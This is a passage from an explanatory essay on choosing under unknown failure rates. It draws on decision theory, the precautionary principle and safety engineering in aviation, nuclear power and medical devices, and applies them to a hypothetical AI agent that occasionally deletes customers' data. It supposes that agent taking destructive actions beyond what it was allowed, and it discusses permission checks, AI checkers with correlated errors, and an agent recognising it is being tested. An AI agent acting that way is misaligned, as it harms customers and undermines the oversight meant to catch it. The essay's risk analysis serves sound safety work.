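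Gärdenfors and Sahlin explain it by giving her a set of probabilities for each match and a degree of reliability for each probability. She discards the unreliable ones, calculates the expected value of a bet under each of the others, and judges the bet by the lowest. Suppose she can win $15 if a certain player wins and lose $10 otherwise. In the first match her only probability is 1/2, so the bet has an expected value of $2.50. In the second her probabilities range from nearly 0 to nearly 1, so the lowest expected value is close to −$10 and she declines.

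*Maxmin expected utility with non-unique prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) derives a rule of this form from conditions on preferences weaker than Savage's. The rule, called *maxmin expected utility*, is to choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest. It fits the usual choices from Ellsberg's second urn. The bet on red has an expected value of $33 whatever the mixture, while the bet on black might be worth nothing. The bet on "black or yellow" has an expected value of $67 whatever the mixture, while "red or yellow" might be worth only $33.

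### Why a range might be the right answer

A set of probabilities can be pictured as a committee. Each member assigns a precise probability to every claim, and together the members hold all the opinions that the evidence allows. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, gives an example that makes this view attractive, although he goes on to reject it. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Any precise probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems arbitrary, and being able to think faster would not help. It seems better to give a range, such as "between 10% and 80%".

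Precise figures can also produce a range. Suppose the agent attempts a wrongful deletion in 1 task in 1,000, and its permission check is out of order in 1 task in 1,000. The company can't multiply the two figures unless the failures are independent. If nobody knows how often they coincide, customers could lose data in anywhere from zero to 1 in 1,000 tasks.

Probability ranges can also come from disagreement between experts, and averaging their opinions can produce a belief that none of them holds. Suppose one expert gives a probability of 1/3 that the agent will attempt a wrongful deletion this month and 1/3 that the check will fail, while another gives 2/3 for each. Both think the two events are independent. The average is 1/2 for each event and 5/18 for both together, but if the events were independent, the probability of both would be 1/4. Someone who prefers the average could answer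 that the events really are linked, because an attempted deletion is evidence that the more pessimistic expert is right. But a manager who sees only the average cannot tell whether it reflects a link between the failures or a disagreement between the experts.

When the committee is split, the manager may be undecided between releasing the agent and holding it back, rather than indifferent. An extra cent of benefit per task would settle the matter if she were indifferent, but it probably won't if she is undecided.

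### Elga's two bets

Elga's objection is that there is no good way for people with ranges to make a series of choices. Let H be the claim that it will rain tomorrow, and suppose that somebody's probability for it runs from 10% to 80%. She cares only about money. She learns that she will be offered two bets in quick succession, and that nothing will change her opinion of the weather in between:

- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
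- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

If she takes both, she gains $5 whatever the weather. Elga thinks refusing both would be irrational, since she would then gain nothing. Someone with a single probability would never refuse both, because bet A is worth taking if the chance of rain is below 60%, bet B is worth taking if it is above 40%, and every probability meets at least one of those conditions. For someone whose range runs from well below 40% to well above 60%, each bet looks optional, so it seems that she may refuse A and then refuse B.

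Several rules for choosing with a range of probabilities allow someone to refuse both bets. The best known is the philosopher Isaac Levi's. He called an option *E-admissible* if it has the highest expected value under at least one probability in the range, and he let people choose among such options on other grounds, such as which has the best worst case. Levi saw that his rule could permit this refusal, and he accepted that.

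Elga considers several ways of avoiding the result. The person could always use the midpoint of her range, 45%. But then she would value a ticket that pays $100 if it rains at exactly $45, and if evidence can justify such a precise price, it is hard to see why it could not justify a precise probability. Alternatively, refusing bet A could narrow her range to 60–80%, so that she would then accept B. But she would have changed her mind about the weather without learning anything about it. By the same logic, someone who put on a suede jacket would have to become confident that it would not rain.

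A more natural idea is that once she refuses A, she should plan to take B and stick to the plan. Elga replies by comparing her with someone who was only ever offered B. Both face the same gains and losses, hold the same opinion about rain and care only about money, so he thinks rationality cannot require one of them to take B and leave it optional for the other. He makes the same reply to the suggestion that each refusal is rational but refusing both in sequence is not.

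Defenders of ranges showed that Elga had missed a case. Suppose a person follows maxmin expected utility, has no idea how likely rain is, and thinks ahead. If she takes A, she will also take B, since the pair guarantees $5 while A alone could lose $10. If she refuses A, she will also refuse B, because B alone could lose $10, and she will end with nothing. She therefore takes A. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga conceded in 2012 that his argument does not defeat this rule. Thinking ahead can help the company too. If it considers only the release, it may refuse because it could lose $45 a task. If it knows that an insurer will then cover every deletion for $3 a task, it can release the agent and be sure of making $2 a task.

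Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong. They defend rules that merely permit refusing both bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the lack of a good rule would not show that ranges misdescribe what people should believe, because someone who is not confused about the facts can still be unable to compare two goods.

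Maxmin expected utility can require people to pay to avoid relevant information, as Elga notes in the errata. An example from the philosopher Roger White shows how. Someone who knows whether a statement is true writes it on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, putting the true one on the heads side, and hides which side is heads. Julie has no idea whether the statement is true. Before she looks at how the coin has landed, her probability for heads is 1/2, and a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails is worth $2.50 to her. When she sees which sentence is on top, she knows the coin landed heads only if that sentence is true, and she has no idea whether it is. Her probability for heads now ranges from 0 to 1, so under the rule she refuses the bet. This will happen whichever sentence she sees, so under the rule she should pay up to $2.50 not to look. A company following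 the rule might similarly prefer not to read a test report whose meaning depends on something it knows nothing about, such as whether the agent recognised that it was being tested.

So Elga's argument gives the company good reason to consider its choices together and to be wary of any rule that makes it worth paying to stay ignorant. But it does not show that the manager must reduce her experts' probability range to one number before choosing.

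### Three options for the agent

Suppose that the earlier $1,000 backup system is not available. The company can only copy the customer's data before each task, which costs $1 a task and reduces the loss from a deletion to $500. It has three options, whose average results per task depend on the deletion rate p:

- Full release yields 5 − 50,000p dollars.
- Release with backups yields 4 − 500p dollars.
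- Holding the agent back yields nothing.

The company thinks p is between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 1,000. The upper limit comes from the 3,000 clean test runs. The lower limit is a guess by the company's most optimistic engineer.

| Option | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | $5.00 | $4.00 | $0 | −$45.00 | $48.50 |
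| Release with backups | $4.00 | $3.99 | $3.95 | $3.50 | $1.00 |
| Hold back | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $5.00 |

One option *dominates* another if it is at least as good whatever the facts are, and better in at least one case. The rate is unknown here, but backups are better than holding back at every rate in the range, so the company can rule out holding back without judging which rates are likely. Backups dominate only on average, since a deletion on a single task would still cost $500. But even at a rate of 1 in 1,000, the company should expect about 1,000 deletions in a million tasks, and it would take 8,000 to cancel the gain.

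Full release is slightly better than backups if the failure rate is below about 1 in 50,000, and worse if it is higher. *Maximin* chooses the option with the best worst case, so it favours backups, which yield at least $3.50 a task. *Minimax regret* compares each option with whatever would have been best at the true rate, and picks the one whose largest shortfall is smallest. That shortfall is at most a dollar a task for backups but could reach $48.50 for full release, so this rule also favours backups. Levi's test allows both options, since each is best at some rate in the range, but someone who then compares worst cases will choose backups.

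To stop paying for backups, the company has to show that the failure rate is below about 1 in 50,000, which would take about 150,000 runs without a failure at 95% confidence. At $1 a run, the test would cost about $150,000. Backups for a million tasks cost $1 million, so the test would be worth buying if the company expected to pass.

### If there are no backups

Without the backups, the company can only release the agent or hold it back, and neither option dominates. The worst case for release is a loss of $45 a task, so by maximin the company should hold the agent back. The largest regret is $45 for release and $5 for holding back, so the company should also hold it back by minimax regret.

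Both rules have well-known faults. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), the economist John Harsanyi imagined a New Yorker offered two jobs, a tedious, badly paid one in New York and a much better one in Chicago that he would have to fly to. The plane might crash, so by maximin he should take the bad job. Maximin would still favour holding the agent back if each task earned $49 instead of $5, even though release would then gain up to $49 a task and lose $1 at worst.

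Minimax regret handles that case better, since the regrets would be $1 for release and $49 for holding back. But its answer can depend on options that nobody would choose. With the original $5 gain, the rule favors holding back. If someone then proposes giving the agent administrator rights on every customer's system, which would gain $60 a task at the lowest rate and lose $100 at the highest, the largest regrets become $100 for that proposal, $60 for holding back and $55 for release. The rule now favors release, although a much worse proposal does not seem to give the company a reason to release its agent.

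Adding an option can also change which choice is best under a rule. If the company can shut the agent down for good after its first deletion, its largest expected loss over the whole deployment falls from $45 million to about $45,000. The largest regret from this option is about $4 million, from stopping an agent that would have been profitable, compared with $5 million for holding back. Under minimax regret, the company should now release the agent and shut it down at the first deletion. Under maximin, it should still hold back, because an expected loss of $45,000 is worse than no loss.

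Maxmin expected utility can be less cautious than maximin if the company has evidence about which rates are likely. Suppose the rate is either 1 in 100 million or 1 in 1,000, and the company can justify putting the probability of the higher rate between 1% and 5%. The expected value of release is then at least $2.50 a task, even though release would lose an average of $45 a task at the higher rate. If the company can't justify any limits on that probability, the lowest expected value is the value at the higher rate, and the two rules give the same answer.

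*Confidence and Decision* (2013), by the economist Brian Hill, proposes using a wider set of probabilities when more is at stake. The company might be fairly confident that the probability of the higher rate is at most 5%, and very confident that it is at most 30%. For a trial of 1,000 tasks, it might use 5% and find release worth at least $2.50 a task. For the full million tasks, it would use 30%, and the lowest expected value would be −$10 a task, so it should hold back. This matches the common-sense view that an estimate good enough for a trial can be too weak for a full launch.

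A company could try to evade the rule by dividing its million tasks into a thousand batches and calling each one a low-stakes decision. This would be less dangerous than it sounds if the company checked the results after every batch, because an agent that failed once in 1,000 tasks would have less than a 1% chance of getting through five batches without a deletion. If the company did not check, it would be making a single decision about a million tasks and should use the wider set.

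### Treating ignorance as equal probability

If the company has no reason to prefer one failure rate to another, it could treat them all as equally likely and calculate the expected value. The result depends on how the company describes what it doesn't know, so this method doesn't remove the need for other rules.

Suppose first that it spreads its belief evenly over the rates between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 1,000. The average rate is about 1 in 2,000, and release loses $20 a task. But 90% of the belief is then on rates above 1 in 10,000, and only 0.1% on rates below 1 in a million. Someone who doesn't even know the order of magnitude might find that absurd, and spread her belief evenly over the logarithm of the rate instead. An interval from 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million then gets as much belief as one from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. For a range from a to b, the average rate is

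(b − a) / ln(b/a)

which is about 1 in 11,500 here, and release gains 66 cents. A third person might spread her belief evenly over the number of tasks per deletion, from 1,000 to 100 million. Almost all of these numbers are in the millions, so the average rate is about 1 in 9 million.

| What the company treats as equally likely | Expected result of release, per task | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Every rate | −$20.00 | Hold back |
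| Every order of magnitude | +$0.66 | Release |
| Every number of tasks per deletion | +$4.99 | Release |

All three people know the same things about the agent. Their expectations over a million tasks range from a loss of $20 million to a gain of nearly $5 million only because they expressed their ignorance in different units.

In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler uses this problem to argue for imprecise probabilities, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises the argument. Someone who suspends judgement about a quantity should treat equal intervals of it alike, and should also suspend judgement about any other quantity that describes the same thing, such as its reciprocal. No single probability distribution can treat equal intervals alike for both a quantity and its reciprocal. Climate scientists work with such a pair when they describe ice in a cloud by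 the rate at which it falls or by the time it stays there.

The logarithmic answer depends on the lower limit as well as the unit. The choice of unit may reflect evidence, since people who estimate rare failures usually think in powers of ten, but the lower limit was a hopeful engineer's guess. If he had said 1 in 10 million instead of 1 in 100 million, release would lose 43 cents a task instead of gaining 66. The company's decision whether to risk $45 million would then depend on the difference between two rates at which the agent would practically never fail.

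The test results don't settle the choice either, because what the company concludes from them depends on its starting beliefs. A statistician might object that the company should start with all failure rates up to 1 and use its 3,000 clean runs to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, rather than only to cut off the range. If it starts by treating every rate as equally likely, it then expects to lose about $11.70 a task. If it instead treats every order of magnitude from 1 in 100 million upwards as equally likely, it expects to gain about $3.30. More tests would eventually bring the two estimates together, but the company has to choose before then.

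The company could instead keep every distribution over the range and favour none of them, but then it may never learn anything. The set includes a distribution that puts all its probability on a rate of 1 in 1,000, and no number of clean runs will change that. Some philosophers conclude that nobody should begin with so wide a set. Others would discard any distribution that made the evidence extremely improbable. The distribution that puts everything on 1 in 1,000, for example, gives 30,000 clean runs a probability of less than one in ten trillion. Discarding distributions this way requires a cut-off, and the 95% confidence limit that gave the company its upper rate is in effect one choice of cut-off.

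To justify releasing the agent without backups, the company needs some evidence that the failure rate is probably low, and a formula that spreads belief evenly across the possible rates doesn't provide it. The company might find in its logs, for instance, that the conditions the tester combined hardly ever occur together.

### The precautionary principle

Governments have faced the same problem in environmental policy. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, they agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. This is one version of the *precautionary principle*. Stronger versions require people to refrain from an activity until someone has shown that it is safe. For the agent, following a stronger version would come close to using maximin.

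Stephen Gardiner (2006), in *A Core Precautionary Principle*, argues that maximin is reasonable in some circumstances, and adapts a list of them from John Rawls. The conditions are:

1. The decision maker has no reliable information about probabilities, or good reason to discount what she has.
2. She cares relatively little about what she could gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
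3. The other options have outcomes that she could hardly accept.
4. The outcomes she considers are realistic.

Harsanyi's New Yorker doesn't meet the first two conditions, because he knows that crashes are very rare and he cares a great deal about the better job. Whether the company meets the second condition depends on whether it has backups. With backups, the cautious option guarantees $3.50 a task and costs at most $1 in lost profit, so the company clearly meets it. Without them, the cautious option guarantees nothing, and the company could be giving up $5 million. A prosperous company might not mind, but one that needs the money to survive would mind very much, as might customers who have no other way of getting the work done.

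Whether the third condition holds depends partly on who bears the loss. A large company could absorb $45 million, but a clinic might never recover from losing its patients' records. Knowing about the failure matters for the fourth condition. If somebody had only imagined the agent deleting data, the company could argue about whether to take the idea seriously. After the tester's demonstration, it can dispute only the rate. It could still reasonably ask whether a rate of 1 in 1,000 is realistic, because at that rate the clean test record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring.

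Gardiner's conditions are matters of degree, so people can disagree about whether they hold. But the conditions still explain why the same person can sensibly be cautious about one unknown frequency and not another.

Cass Sunstein (2005), in *Laws of Fear*, objects that the strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including the precaution itself. A regulator who keeps a new drug off the market until its safety is certain protects patients from side effects but leaves others without treatment. A ban on nuclear power may mean burning more coal. Similarly, both releasing the agent and refusing to release it carry risks. Sunstein argues that the principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks, and they tend to overlook familiar risks more than new ones. He still supports a narrower principle for catastrophes to which people cannot assign probabilities.

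Daniel Steel (2015), in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, replies that the objection succeeds only against careless versions of the principle. He argues that a usable version must specify how serious the harm must be, how much evidence of it is needed, and what precaution to take. The precaution must then pass a test of *consistency*, meaning that the same standards of harm and evidence must not also count against the precaution. If several precautions pass, *efficiency* favours the one with the lowest costs.

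Suppose the company adopts a rule of taking precautions against any harm to customers that someone has shown to be possible and that could exceed $1 million in total. The rule covers full release, because a thousand deletions would cost $50 million. It might also cover holding the agent back, if customers rely on the agent to repair a security flaw that attackers have already exploited elsewhere. In that case, holding back fails the consistency test. Release with backups passes, because even a thousand deletions would then cost only $500,000 and the repairs would go ahead. If no customer depended on the agent for anything urgent, holding back would also pass, but release with backups would be more efficient because it sacrifices less.

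When there are no backups and the rule forbids both remaining options, Steel would revise the standards until some precaution passes, for example by requiring a more serious harm or stronger evidence before the rule applies. But a company that revises its standards after seeing the results could keep revising them until they permit whatever it already wanted to do. It can make this harder by writing the standards down before the tester reports and having someone who does not profit from the release approve any later change.

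## How engineering accepts failures it cannot put a rate on

Manufacturers of medical devices have to write down which risks they will accept before they assess a product. *Medical devices* (2020), guidance from the International Organization for Standardization, explains that the results might otherwise influence the criteria. Engineers who know how often parts fail can state these criteria as numbers. When they don't know, they have other ways of approving a product, which the company whose agent can delete data might borrow.

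### Acceptance by number

The best-known numerical limits come from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as normally unacceptable whatever the benefits. It considers a yearly risk below about 1 in a million broadly acceptable. Anything in between is tolerable only if whoever creates the risk has made it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). HSE also proposes that the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site should not exceed 1 in 5,000 a year.

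To meet the ALARP test, an employer must keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than the risk reduction is worth. HSE notes that the courts have given little guidance on what "grossly" means. The test is stricter than Learned Hand's formula, under which the $4 human reviewer was worth paying for only if the agent would otherwise delete data more than once in 12,500 tasks. If "grossly" meant ten times, the company would have to pay for the reviewer at any frequency above 1 in 125,000.

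HSE decides few cases by applying the limits. Even in farming and forestry, about 1 worker in 13,000 died at work in 1999–2000, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000, and HSE admits that its limits "rarely bite". Its inspectors rely heavily on whether an employer follows established good practice for a hazard, which they can check without estimating a probability.

Aviation regulators use a much smaller number. They call a failure condition catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. According to the training company Sassofia (2024), European rules say the average probability of each such condition should be no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. American guidance uses the same figure.

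Regulators originally derived the limit of one failure per billion flight hours from the accident record. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures in the aircraft's systems had caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which allowed one accident from system failures per 10 million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and allotted each a hundredth of that total. Setting the total first avoids the mistake of accepting each small risk separately and ignoring the sum, although the figure of 100 was only an assumption.

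Engineers can't test a new aircraft for a billion hours before it is approved, so they calculate its failure rate from the failure rates of its parts, which they can measure. Suppose 1,000 pumps of one type have run for 10,000 hours each and failed 100 times in total. That is one failure per 100,000 hours. If an aircraft has two such pumps and they fail independently, the probability that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion.

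Calculating a failure rate requires many similar parts, similar conditions of use, and failures that do not share a cause. *Random failures* often meet these requirements because they come from physical processes such as corrosion, heat and wear. Even then, the analyst has to choose the right records. HSE warns that too small a sample of past accidents can mislead, while too broad a sample may include accidents that developed differently.

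*Systematic failures* come from mistakes in design, software or instructions, and they recur whenever the conditions that trigger them do. ISO gives the example of a database whose designers never decided what it should do when full. It may work perfectly for years and then overwrite a patient's records. A second copy of the program would fill up and fail in the same way, so engineers can't multiply the failure rates of the two copies as they did for the pumps. They usually can't measure a very low rate by testing either, because the tests would take too long.

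### Medical devices

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, requires manufacturers to estimate the probability and severity of each harm and compare them with their own criteria, but it does not set an acceptable level of risk. ISO/TR 24971, the guidance on applying the standard, explains what to do when the probability is missing. The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted the guidance unchanged as *IS/ISO/TR 24971* (2020).

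The guidance includes a worked example of an electric shock. The insulation on a wire has a 1 in 100 chance of cracking. The chances that it then falls off, that the user turns the device on, and that the user removes the cover are each 1 in 10. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 100,000 chance that the user is exposed to a live wire. The chance that this exposure kills the user is 1 in 1,000, so the overall probability of death is 1 in 100 million.

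If the manufacturer knows the chance of death after exposure but not the chance of exposure, or the reverse, the guidance suggests setting the unknown probability to 1. In the example, an unknown chance of exposure would raise the estimated probability of death to 1 in 1,000. This method can show that a risk is acceptable when the known probability is so small that the total is negligible. A 1 in 1,000 chance of death is not negligible, so the manufacturer should make the cover safer.

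Clause 5.5.3 covers risks whose probability nobody can estimate. Its examples include software failure, sabotage, and infection with the agent of mad cow disease, when scientists did not know precisely how infectious it was. The manufacturer should first try to give a broad range for the probability or establish an upper limit. If it can't, it must judge the risk by severity alone. It should then try to prevent the dangerous situation or stop it from causing harm. If neither is possible, it should make the harm less severe.

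Manufacturers can use severity alone to decide how much protection a device needs, although as a test of acceptability it would seem to rule out any software that could kill someone. In one example from the guidance, a ventilator's software could fail and force air into a patient's lungs at dangerous pressure. The manufacturer can fit a blower too weak to reach that pressure, or add a valve that releases the excess. With the weak blower, the software can't cause this particular injury however often it fails, so nobody needs to know the failure rate.

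IEC/TR 80002-1 (2009), a technical report on medical software from the International Electrotechnical Commission, takes the same approach. According to a summary by BSI, the British standards body, manufacturers should concentrate on finding faults that could cause harm and points where something could interrupt the chain of events leading to harm, because software doesn't wear out and the probability of a dangerous fault is very hard to estimate. They should usually evaluate the remaining risk on severity alone.

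A manufacturer that considers only severity can't tell which of two potentially fatal faults to deal with first, even if one might occur every week and the other once a century. It may also ignore useful evidence. The company with the agent has 3,000 clean test runs, which suggest that the failure rate is no worse than 1 in 1,000. Under clause 5.5.3, the company should use that bound before it falls back on severity.

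### The 100% assumption

IEC 62304, the main standard for developing medical device software, used to be stricter. If a software malfunction could cause a hazard, manufacturers had to assume a 100% probability that it would happen, according to the 2006 edition quoted by the Johner Institute, a consultancy for device manufacturers. The rule existed because there was no agreement on how to estimate that probability with traditional statistics.

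The rule helped to sort software into three safety classes. Software belongs in class A if it cannot injure anyone, class B if it could cause a minor injury, and class C if it could cause serious injury or death. A manufacturer has to do more to document and check software in the higher classes. Because the manufacturer must assume that the software will fail, it cannot avoid this work by claiming that failure is unlikely.

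Some auditors took the rule more broadly and assumed a 100% chance of software failure when deciding whether the final risk was acceptable. The Johner Institute objects that almost no standalone program could pass such a test. Suppose a program tells nurses which drug to give, and the manufacturer assumes that it is always wrong. If nurses miss one error in ten, and one in ten of the affected patients suffers serious harm, the program would seriously harm a patient once in every 100 uses. The example scale in the ISO guidance classes any rate of 1 in 1,000 or more as "frequent", its highest band. A program that only displays information also has no hardware to which the manufacturer could add a safeguard, such as the valve on a ventilator.

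Georg Heidenreich, who followed the discussions in the standards committee, replied that the assumption was only ever for classification. A 2015 amendment made this explicit. A manufacturer must still set the probability of failure to 1 when choosing a safety class, but may use a more realistic figure when estimating the risk.

The source of the realistic figure is less clear. The Johner Institute suggests that a manufacturer can assume at most one failure in 100 uses if it follows good development practice and its tests run nearly all the code. Proven software should do at least ten times better. The institute doesn't derive these figures from failure data, and running a line of code in a test doesn't show that the line is correct for every input. With a failure rate of 1 in 100, the nurses' program would seriously harm one patient in every 10,000 uses, which is still in the second-highest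 band. Many manufacturers therefore still lack the figure they need to pass a sensible test, even though the amendment removed the impossible one.

### Aircraft

Aircraft brakes are the clearest example of accepting a failure without knowing its rate. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, exempts certain single brake failures from the usual rules on probability because brakes can fail in such varied circumstances that nobody can determine the frequency or outcome in a structured way. Another rule instead requires that no single failure more than double the aircraft's braking distance. The agency considers this limit safe enough without an analysis of how often the failure happens.

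For evacuation equipment, manufacturers have to include particular design features or show that the equipment itself is reliable, because so many different events can lead to an evacuation that nobody can say how likely one is.

For most other systems, the rule is that no single failure may be catastrophic. A designer has to assume that any one part or connection will fail during a flight, "regardless of its probability". Even a designer who could prove that a valve fails only once in a trillion hours would have to make the aircraft able to survive that failure. The FAA defines a single failure to include any set of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent. If a fault in one power cable can stop two pumps, the loss of both counts as a single failure. The rule also depends on judging severity correctly, as the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX showed.

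In 1989, United Airlines Flight 232 lost all hydraulic power when the fan disc in its tail engine burst. The aircraft had three separate hydraulic systems. If each had failed independently once in 10,000 hours, the chance of losing all three in the same hour would have been one in a trillion. But fragments of the disc cut the lines of all three. The crew reached a runway at Sioux City, Iowa, but 112 of the 296 people on board died.

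Engine discs store so much energy that a casing strong enough to stop a large piece would be too heavy to fly. Manufacturers limit how long each disc stays in service, but they also have to design the rest of the aircraft as though one will burst. Under American guidance from 1997, they assume that a third of a disc flies out with enough energy to cut through everything in its path. They work out which paths would be catastrophic, then move or separate pipes and cables until the chance that a burst causes a catastrophe is no more than 1 in 20. Engineers can calculate that chance from drawings of the aircraft, without knowing how often discs burst.

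People accept the 1 in 20 figure, uncomfortable as it is by itself, because disc bursts are rare and the manufacturer has taken every practicable precaution. A new disc design might behave differently from earlier ones, but engineers have a long service record for discs, so the overall risk is better understood than it would be for a new kind of AI system.

Software needs another method. Under DO-178C, an industry standard that aviation regulators accept, engineers assign software a level from A to E according to the worst failure condition to which it could contribute. Level A is for catastrophic conditions and requires developers to meet 71 objectives. For example, their tests have to show that each true-or-false condition in each decision the program makes can change that decision by itself. Level D, for minor failure conditions, requires 26 objectives, and level E requires none.

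DO-178C does not assign failure rates to these levels, so an engineer may not enter "level A" into a calculation as one failure in a billion hours. The FAA likewise describes development assurance as a way to gain confidence that people have found and corrected errors. When an airliner with level A software meets its numerical target, the calculation therefore covers only random hardware failures. Engineers deal with software errors separately, by controlling how people write and check the code.

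### Nuclear power

Nuclear regulators choose *design-basis accidents* that a plant must survive without releasing dangerous amounts of radiation. For a water-cooled reactor, the standard example is a complete break in the largest coolant pipe. No commercial reactor has had this accident, so nobody can calculate its frequency from past cases. The designer must still assume that the pipe breaks, that the plant loses outside electricity at the same time, and that one component of the emergency cooling system is broken. American rules require the system to keep the metal tubes around the fuel below 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C) under these conditions.

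A design basis works only if the chosen accidents are demanding enough. Designers hoped that a plant able to survive the largest break would also survive smaller ones. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a valve stuck open and let coolant escape much more slowly than it would in the largest break. The operators misunderstood their instruments and reduced the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The pumps could easily have handled the leak, but the designers' calculations had not included operators turning the pumps down.

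*Defence in depth* is meant to protect a nuclear plant when one set of assumptions proves wrong. In 1996 the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group set out five levels of protection, each after the first designed for the case where the previous one has failed. The first level is careful design to prevent faults. If a fault occurs, control systems should detect and correct it, and if they don't, safety systems should contain the resulting accident. If the core is damaged, staff should limit the damage and keep the containment building intact. If radiation still escapes, emergency services should protect the people nearby.

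Levels can also fail together. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power, and then a tsunami about 14 metres high overwhelmed defences designed for about 6 metres and flooded the backup generators and electrical equipment. In 2008, the operator, TEPCO, had calculated that a wave could exceed 15 metres, but it doubted the estimate and asked for further study instead of building higher defences. TEPCO could describe the failure and knew it would be severe, but had no frequency it trusted. It could have moved some generators to higher ground without first settling how often such a wave would occur.

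HSE's approach to scientific uncertainty would have led to the same conclusion. When there is good reason to believe that serious harm could occur, but nobody can estimate the risk with confidence, HSE recommends constructing credible scenarios and planning for them. If a chemical might cause cancer, for instance, a regulator can assume that it does and impose strict controls on exposure.

### Assuming that the AI fails

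In all three industries, when engineers don't know how often a failure will happen, they assume it will happen and limit the harm it can do. They also take more care where the harm would be worse, and monitor the product in use. Each of these steps is harder for an AI system, though some are still very useful.

Suppose the company assumes that its agent will try to delete the wrong data in every task and that every attempt will succeed. Full release would then lose almost $50,000 a task. Release with backups, which cost $1 a task and reduce the harm from a deletion to $500, would lose $496 a task. The company would have to reject release with backups, even though it is better than holding the agent back at every failure rate consistent with the company's tests. The earlier objection to the 100% assumption applies here too, because using it as a test of acceptability ignores the evidence that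 the agent usually behaves well.

Assuming that the agent attempts a wrongful deletion in every task works much better for designing a safeguard, because the company then doesn't need to know how often the agent goes wrong. Under that assumption, a permission check has to block all but 1 in 10,000 of the attempts for the company to break even. The company can test the check by sending it 30,000 varied commands that it should block, which might take a few minutes. If it blocks them all, the company has a 95% upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on the share that gets through, provided the test commands resemble those the agent would produce.

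The company also has to decide which failure to assume. A nuclear engineer can find the largest pipe on a drawing, but an agent that can run any command has no equivalent list of parts that might break. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, points out that the specification of a learned component is its set of training examples. These can't cover every possible input, so the specification is always incomplete. The report also describes many uses of machine learning as "open worlds", where a system will meet things its training didn't include.

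One way around this is to assume the worst that the agent's permissions allow. An agent that can edit only one folder can at worst destroy that folder. If it has administrator access to every customer's system, the worst case is so bad that no company could accept it, and the assumption offers little guidance except to reduce the permissions. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that a general-purpose model has so many possible applications that evaluating its risk is intractable. Khlaaf proposes borrowing the *operational design domain* from driverless cars, a description of the conditions in which a system is supposed to work. An engineer can then ask what might go wrong inside those conditions and what happens if the system leaves them.

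For the company, that might mean an agent that sorts invoices in one folder during office hours. That would be far easier to assess, but customers may have wanted the agent because it could do other things. As the company learns more, it could expand the agent's permissions one use at a time. A developer that offers one chatbot to the public has much less control over what people do with it.

### Limiting the harm when safeguards share a weakness

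A simple device can protect people from a complicated system if the dangerous condition is easy to recognise. *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems* (Valiaveedu, 2026) describes a "Guardian Angel", a conventional system with fixed rules that runs beside the AI and takes over when the risk rises. Engineers can then use the AI for performance and rely on the conventional system for safety. The ventilator's valve does the same job, and so does a program that blocks every deletion outside a temporary folder.

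Many AI failures have no sign as simple as the excess pressure a valve can detect. No comparable device can tell whether a medical answer is subtly wrong or a long program contains a security flaw. A developer may use a second AI model to check the first, which can catch many errors, but the two models may have learned from similar data and make similar mistakes.

As with the agent and its guard, the company then can't just multiply the two failure rates. If the agent attempts a wrongful deletion once in 1,000 tasks and the second model misses 1 typical error in 100, multiplying gives one loss in 100,000 tasks. But if the same unusual folder names cause errors in both models, the second might miss half of the first one's errors, and data would be lost once in 2,000 tasks, five times the break-even rate.

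Developing programs separately does not guarantee that they will fail independently. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program separately, then ran all the versions on a million test cases. Programs failed on the same cases far more often than independence would predict. Language models may be worse. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues found that on one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The questions offered a limited choice of answers, so some agreement would occur by chance, but the result still gives little support for multiplying two models' failure rates to estimate how often both will fail.

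Following the aviation rule, a sensible default is to count the joint failure of the agent and its AI checker as a single failure unless the company can show that they fail independently. The company should then work out what harm that failure could cause. If the harm is severe, it would need a different kind of protection, such as a backup that neither model can reach.

Even a rule about when to use an AI agent may depend on machine learning. A driverless car that is allowed to operate only in good weather has to recognise fog. The National Academies warn that if the car uses a learned vision system for this, the system's errors can let the car leave its approved conditions without detecting it. A company can avoid part of this problem by defining its agent's limits in terms that ordinary software can check, such as folder names, times and amounts spent.

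### What careful development proves

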